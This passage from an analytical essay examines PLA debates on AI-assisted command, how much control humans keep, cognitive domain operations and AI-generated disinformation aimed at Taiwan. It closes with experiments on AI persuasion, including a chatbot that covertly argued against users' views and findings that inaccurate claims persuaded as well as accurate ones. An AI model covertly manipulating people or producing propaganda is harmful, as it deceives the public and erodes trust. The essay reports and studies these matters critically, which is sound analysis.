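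Zhang and Meng also advise commanders to stop looking for the best plan, because it keeps changing in a fast battle. The machine should list the options with their odds and downsides, and the commander should choose one that is good enough and adaptable. Soldiers, drones and lower command posts should be able to keep a basic loop going among themselves if an enemy destroys a headquarters.

They don't mention that whoever sets their filter decides what the commander never sees. The first sign of a surprise attack may be one odd report that matches nothing in the records, and the filter could discard it as noise.

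A month earlier, on October 20, the *PLA Daily* published *把握好智能化联合作战筹划中的辩证关系* (Yang, 2026), an essay on balancing competing demands in AI-assisted joint planning. Yang argues that humans should set the goals, give final approval to plans, decide how to deploy core forces and make the decisions that carry major risks, while using the machine as a tool to sort data, test plans and give warnings. Yang's reasons are partly practical, since an enemy may poison the training data or exploit a flaw in an algorithm, and a system may give advice that it can't explain.

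Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, seems more willing to let machines decide. Syzov's (2026) news report, *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, covers Zhu's article in *China Military Science*, a leading Chinese defense journal. According to Syzov, Zhu wants the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data, use algorithms to create optimal plans, and use AI to automate decisions in real time. This conflicts with Zhang and Meng's view of optimal plans and, at first sight, with Yang's view of human control.

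The second disagreement may only be about which decisions they mean, and a news summary is too short to settle it. Iida reports that Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science had already proposed a way to divide such decisions in 2019.

| Level of command | Role for AI | What stays with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Leading role, including command of air, missile and network defense | Politically sensitive, special or unusually complex operations |
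| Campaign | Some authority over planning, tasks, targets and resources | The rest of that authority |
| Strategic | Assistance only | Personnel, starting and ending combat, weapons of mass casualties |

Even with this division, human control can weaken. Yang wants commanders to fix the overall framework of a plan but lets the system fine-tune the details within minutes or even seconds. Nobody can review changes that come every few seconds, and enough small changes can add up to a different plan. Sheng and colleagues are more open about where this might lead, describing people moving from "in the loop", where they approve each step, to "on the loop", where they supervise, and perhaps eventually outside it. They still want humans to have final control and would send a decision back to a person whenever the system's confidence is low, but this safeguard fails when the system is wrong and its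 confidence is high.

In 2017 Kania suspected that the PLA might be quicker than Western armies to take people out of the loop, because its senior commanders distrust their subordinates and already bypass them to direct small units. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, likewise expects AI to tighten central control. Sheng and colleagues, by contrast, appear to want many small "micro-decision centers" that act on their own, though under rules written in advance from above. Such a system could operate in a decentralized way and still appeal to a leadership that doesn't trust its junior officers.

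The 2020 *PLA Daily* writer recognized that speed itself is dangerous. When AI leaves each side less time to respond, both have more reason to strike first, and a misjudgment at the strategic level could be catastrophic.

### New form of war or better informatized war

PLA authors have never agreed whether intelligentized warfare is new. Li Shijiang and colleagues placed it in the same line as gunpowder and the steam engine, technologies that changed weapons, then organization, and finally war itself. Ren and Jing called it the highest form of informatized war but also said it supersedes informatized war. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering was certain it would be informatized war at a higher level and thought it might also be a revolution, depending on how AI developed.

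In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, a study of AI's effect on the form of war, the Chinese civilian scholars Jia and Wang (2020) argue firmly for continuity. They treat the AI of that time as a tool for processing data according to clear rules. They argue that it improves individual units, allows looser networks and speeds up the OODA loop, but that the result is still informatized war, now fought with intelligent units.

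Among outside analysts, Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the best case for continuity. He points out that PLA strategists want AI for a purpose they already had, to paralyze an opponent's information systems, while American discussions focus on drones and firepower. He is less convincing on one sentence of the 2019 white paper, though his case doesn't depend on it. The Chinese phrase, 向信息化战争演变, means "evolve *toward* informatized war", as the official English version has it, but Dahm reads it as an evolution *in* informatized war.

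Iida traces the disagreement to different forecasts. Writers who expected AI to match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon saw a new form of war, while those who expected it to remain an assistant saw the old form continuing. AI has advanced very quickly since then, which counts against the second forecast. Yet Yang still described the machine as an assistant in October 2026, so better AI alone has not ended the disagreement. Dahm is probably right about the concept's purpose, but those who see a break have a stronger case about the method if machines take over much of the decision-making.

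Analysts also disagree about how official the idea has become. Bassler and Noon wrote in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (September 2021) that the PLA had adopted neither a definition of intelligentization nor a formal plan for it. Mayer argued in October 2025 that the 2020 textbook had "codified" the concept and made it the dominant paradigm of future war.

Mayer's claim goes too far. The textbook's editors may well have seen the secret strategic guidelines, but Wuthnow notes that the book isn't doctrine as such. He finds that it adds intelligentization to most of the chapters on individual services, and that one new passage places "intelligentized features" within informatized local wars. This is closer to continuity than to a new paradigm, and Wuthnow concludes that the book does not fundamentally rethink Chinese strategy. Mayer quotes no passage that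 would outweigh this. The book does show that by 2020 intelligentization had moved from newspaper essays into the education of senior officers, a shift that Bassler and Noon's description leaves out.

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for CNA, surveyed the debate through articles by Chinese writers. The writers had no agreed definition of intelligentized warfare, but they commonly expected AI to speed up the OODA loop and widely supported keeping humans in control. Reading many authors guards against mistaking one enthusiast's views for those of the whole PLA. But published articles can't reveal secret plans or working equipment, and the study, described as preliminary in its subtitle, is now five years old.

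A change in the military strategic guidelines would be much stronger evidence. Dahm compares the 2019 white paper with the 2002 one, which announced a trend toward informatization and set off a similar debate. The CMC adopted a guideline for informatized conditions within two years of the 2002 paper. Five years after the 2019 paper, *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰* (Chai and Hsieh 2024), a Taiwanese study of China's military intelligentization, still treated a guideline for intelligentized war as a future possibility.

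### Signs of adoption

At a July 2026 study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, Xi Jinping called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology. His call shows that the subject is a priority, but leaders also make such calls when progress is slow.

The evidence on chips is more concrete. Syzov reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military had tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, which are widely used to train and run AI. They included laboratories at Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, which belong to a group of elite universities with close ties to the defense industry. The attempts suggest that the laboratories wanted better hardware than they could easily get in China. But the attempts don't show how many chips arrived or whether any went into a command system, and these universities also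 do plenty of civilian research.

American export controls were meant to make this difficult. Chai and Hsieh judged in December 2024 that these and other obstacles would keep China behind the United States in military AI in the short term, though the PLA could partly compensate by focusing on particular fields or combining existing equipment in new ways. Their estimate of the gap is now two years old and may no longer hold, because AI changes quickly.

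Wargaming is the clearest example of the PLA using AI in command work. Chang names two decision systems, 戰顱 ("War Skull") and 先知 ("Prophet"), and says they greatly shorten the OODA loop. They can also fill gaps in an incomplete picture, which worries Chang because Taiwan plans to protect its forces partly by hiding them. A system that correctly infers where a missile launcher has gone could defeat that plan without detecting the launcher.

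Chang is writing to persuade Taiwan's navy to build its own AI systems, and so has reason to assume the worst about the threat. A wargame also gives the software clean data and a programmed opponent. A live exercise in which the opposing side jams the links and plants false targets would be a harder test, and neither the chip orders nor the wargames can substitute for it.

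## From information to the human mind: cognitive domain operations and 制脑权

A commander or government with working radars, open radio links and good software can still decide to give up. The PLA has long wanted to bring about that decision by means other than force. In 2003 it added the "three warfares" (三战) to its regulations on political work. Public opinion warfare (舆论战) uses the media to build support for China's cause and undermine support for the enemy's. Psychological warfare (心理战), which is also part of joint campaigns, attacks morale and judgment. Legal warfare (法律战) presents China's actions as legal and the other side's as illegal.

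The three warfares are mostly about getting a message across. Cognitive domain operations (认知域作战) aim more broadly at perception, will and judgment, in peace as well as in war. Their stated goal is mind superiority (制脑权, *zhi nao quan*), which *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019) explains as shaping or even controlling how an enemy thinks and decides. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited in *China and Cognitive Warfare* (Darbey, 2024), argues that information warfare controls only the flow of information, whereas cognitive warfare also governs how people interpret and respond to it.

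### From enemy commanders to whole societies

The idea of a cognitive domain of war began in the United States, where a 2001 Defense Department report on network-centric warfare divided war into physical, information and cognitive domains. PLA authors who took up the idea around 2005 wrote mainly about how enemy commanders make decisions in wartime and had little interest in the internet.

The subject widened because of the Party's own fears. Its leaders believed that the US government had used social media to stir up revolutions, including those of the Arab Spring. Zeng Huafeng, a theorist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and his coauthor Shi Haiming set out the idea of "national cognitive security" in a 2013 article and published a book on mind superiority in 2014. Beauchamp-Mustafaga credits them with being the first in the PLA to show a wide audience how the internet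 could sway an entire nation's opinion.

Zeng told the *PLA Daily* in June 2014 that an attacker could win mind superiority in four ways. It could manipulate perceptions through propaganda, or cut people off from their historical memory, leaving them open to new values. It could also change the ideology of a country's elites by changing how they think, or "deconstruct" national symbols to weaken people's sense of who they are.

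Much of this describes what the Party thinks its enemies are doing to China. According to Darbey, Zeng advises China to counter several of these tactics by holding to its ideals, protecting its cultural identity and guarding against "historical nihilism", the Party's name for accounts of the past that discredit it. Within a few years, PLA journals were discussing the same kind of operation against enemy populations in peacetime.

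Such tactics would work slowly, if at all, because people do not quickly lose their connection to their country's history. Their success would also be hard to measure. An air force can find out fairly quickly whether it controls the sky, but an attacker trying to change a nation's beliefs would have to rely on opinion polls and guesswork.

### How beliefs are supposed to decide a war

PLA texts use one name for two different activities. The first is deceiving commanders in wartime. A 2013 teaching guide from the Academy of Military Science recommends creating "information chaos" and planting false information in the enemy's systems so that its headquarters gives the wrong orders. An article from December 2011 proposed imitating the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders. This is close to ordinary information operations. The attacker needs to fool only a few people, only until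 they act, and does not need to weaken their loyalty to their country.

The other activity is influencing a whole society, mostly in peacetime, and it needs a longer chain of events. The attacker first has to choose whom to influence. A 2018 framework from researchers at Zeng's university includes "cognitive survey technology", which would turn people's motivations, emotions and needs into measurable signals. An attacker could then play on people's existing fears and mistrust, which is presumably easier than giving them new beliefs. According to a 2022 *PLA Daily* article that Darbey cites, the aim is to weaken the enemy's will to fight and create doubts in its decision-making. Josh Baughman, an analyst at the China Aerospace Studies Institute, says the PLA wants to influence "how, not what, people think" (quoted in Gershaneck 2026, *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*).

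Cognitive operations also make use of military power. The PLA Air Force has published pictures, reportedly fake, of its H-6K bombers flying close to Taiwan's mountains. If enough Taiwanese voters conclude from such pictures that resistance is hopeless, or that the Americans won't come, their government might cut the defense budget, hesitate to mobilize, or accept terms it would otherwise have refused. China would then have turned a military advantage into a political result without using force. The US Defense Department's 2024 report on the PLA, which Gershaneck also quotes, describes similar purposes: keeping outsiders from joining a war, polarizing a society, and frightening an opponent into surrender.

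Any step in this chain could have the opposite effect, because frightened people sometimes arm themselves. Takagi warned in 2022 that Chinese missile attacks on American forces could rouse the US public and lead to the full-scale intervention that China wants to prevent.

### What the PLA expects from AI

PLA authors hope AI will remove the limits that labor and language place on cognitive domain operations. The Diplomat (2024) describes growing expectations in the PLA that deepfakes (realistic fake videos) and machine translation will give it an edge, and perhaps even let it win without fighting. In a June 2019 article, staff of Base 311, the psychological warfare unit, said they wanted to replace manually run false accounts with software that writes posts and adapts them to their audience. *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith,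 2024) reports PLA-directed translation research that supports influence operations, including those against targets other than Taiwan and the United States.

Engineers at Base 311 wrote in 2018 that the PLA had done little research on equipment for operating on mainstream social networks and needed better language processing. A year earlier, a graduate student at a PLA political college had worried that mainland phrasing would reveal the origin of Chinese posts on a popular Taiwanese forum. Both descriptions of the technology are now out of date, because commercial language models write fluently in almost any style. It is harder to find out whether the PLA has organized itself to use them well.

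### Mind control or faster decisions

Analysts disagree about how literally to take the word "control", and one has changed his emphasis. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, wrote in 2022 that the core of intelligentized warfare is direct control of the enemy's will. His main example comes from a book by Pang Hongliang, who writes about intelligence superiority. In the example, a tiny robot, perhaps built to look like a small animal, enters the room of a president or senior commander and threatens that person or their family. Propaganda then prepares the public to accept whatever the victim concedes.

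Takagi made clear that this was Pang's scenario and not an official plan. But he also cited the 2019 defense white paper to argue that Xi Jinping had officially adopted Pang's theory. That goes too far, since the passage he quoted doesn't mention anybody's will. He cited only Pang's book for his claim that "Chinese thinkers" put control of the will at the core of the concept.

In a March 2026 interview, *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, Takagi (2026) said that people often misunderstand China's plans as dramatic "mind control". He now sees the central question as whether AI has become an established part of PLA doctrine and planning, so that it speeds up China's decisions and disrupts its adversaries'. In the *PLA Daily* essays on military theory he had studied from 2023 and 2024, most of the practical uses of AI were situational awareness, decision support and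 unmanned weapons, and cognitive domain operations mainly meant mass persuasion. He considers the intimidation of senior leaders largely theoretical.

Gershaneck still defends the literal reading. He writes that the Party seeks "mind control" and warns of "NeuroStrike", a label for weapons that would damage the brain. Some senior Chinese officers do talk this way. *Minds at War* (Kania 2020) quotes Major General He Fuchu, then a vice president of the Academy of Military Science, predicting that the human brain will become "a new combat space". He also expected weapons that interfere with consciousness. But these predictions are poor evidence that China has such weapons. Gershaneck's line about light waves and microwaves that cause hallucinations comes from the 2018 university framework, which listed technologies expected to matter.

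The vocabulary makes these texts easy to overread. Kania explains that 脑控, "brain control", mainly refers to a person's brain controlling a machine through an interface, while 控脑, with the characters reversed, means controlling a brain. Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that 制脑权 can also refer to joining humans and machines, and some PLA authors treat it as a synonym for 制智权, intelligence superiority. By analogy with command of the air, 制脑权 should mean that one side can think clearly and the other can't, which is far short of controlling the other side's minds. Zeng's four tactics are more ambitious than keeping an opponent from thinking clearly, but they are still forms of propaganda.

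Takagi's later view fits the PLA's writings better. Theorists and scientists make the grandest claims, while the engineers at Base 311, who would have to do the work, were asking for better software.

### Campaigns against Taiwan

Taiwan's government said China interfered in the island's November 2018 elections through traditional and social media. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks Base 311 was probably responsible for disinformation during the campaign, though the evidence is only suggestive. Anonymous Taiwanese officials blamed the Strategic Support Force, Base 311's parent organization, and the unit's engineers published their article on social networks a month before the vote. Other researchers suspected the Party's propaganda and United Front departments or private contractors.

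According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026), the agency counted more than 2.5 million pieces of false or disputed information from China in the first nine months of 2026, up about 48 percent. In Rappler's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of elections* (2026), the agency says that state media introduce a story, and troll networks and public relations firms then spread it with fake accounts, AI-generated videos and coordinated comments. The count measures output, so a post that nobody reads counts the same as one that a million people share. It also depends on what the agency considers "disputed".

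*China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes two cases that are easier to examine. In one, someone at a Chinese content farm, a website that mass-produces cheap articles, published a post that still contained a line from an AI prompt. The line was an instruction to write a version of the article for Taiwanese readers, in traditional characters and at most 500 words. It was gone within two minutes, but a research team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the editing history. This is good evidence that somebody was using AI to write for Taiwan, though it doesn't show who ordered the work or whether any reader believed it.

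The second case is a network of accounts that Meta reported disrupting in March 2026. The accounts were run from China, posed as Taiwanese, promoted Beijing's views and criticized Taiwan's ruling party. The network spent about $15,000 on advertising, a tiny sum in national politics, and seems to have relied on people rather than AI. Neither case points to a particular PLA unit.

This evidence also doesn't show that votes changed. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports experts' view that disinformation can erode trust in democracy even when it doesn't directly influence voters. That is plausible and would suit a doctrine that works through mistrust, but it is very hard to measure because people also distrust politicians for reasons unrelated to China. Suspicion also spreads without foreign help. In October, a Taiwanese politician insinuated that people posting online in support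 of a Taipei mayoral candidate were paid propagandists.

### What persuasion experiments can tell

Two experiments from 2026 measured persuasion directly, though neither studied the PLA, China or war. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The third used only the ordinary chatbot.

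*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues. The humans included champion debaters and professional canvassers, with prizes of up to £1,000 on offer. AI was more persuasive than every group. Months later, the researchers asked many of the same people for their opinions again.

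| Source of persuasion | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Covert chatbot, over eight weeks (Kalla) | 1 |
| One openly persuasive AI conversation (Kalla) | 21 |
| One AI conversation, immediately afterwards (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 |
| The same AI conversation, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 |
| One conversation with a human, immediately afterwards (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 7.3 |
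| The same human conversation, 5 to 10 months later | 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero |

(The two studies used different scales, so Kalla's 21 and the 12.9 are not directly comparable.)

AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded more people, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, which matters for propaganda because it doesn't need to be accurate.

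The people in these conversations had agreed to take part in a study and typically chatted for 14 minutes. A foreign government can't get a whole population to do that, so Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects that AI's persuasive ability will be hard to turn into real influence. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of it working outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology. Some of the lack of evidence may be because such influence is hard to detect.

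These results are discouraging for an attacker seeking influence in peacetime. The covert method, which most resembles what a foreign state would try, barely worked, and the effects of open persuasion mostly faded. But the results aren't conclusive, because a state can continue for years instead of eight weeks, and a shift of a single point can decide a close election. Kalla's chatbot also had to wait for one economic policy to come up, so some people may have heard little of its argument.

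A crisis over Taiwan might last days, in which case an attacker would care about the large immediate effect and much less about its fading over ten months. But changing an answer about a British policy, or giving part of a £1 bonus to charity (which Hackenburg's team also tested), doesn't show what people would do under bombardment. Fear could make them easier to persuade or make them stop listening to the side bombing them.

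The experiments have almost no bearing on whether commanders can be deceived. A forged order succeeds if an officer believes it is genuine, whatever the officer thinks of China. Armies guard against forgeries with codes, return calls and second sources, none of which depends on anyone's political views.
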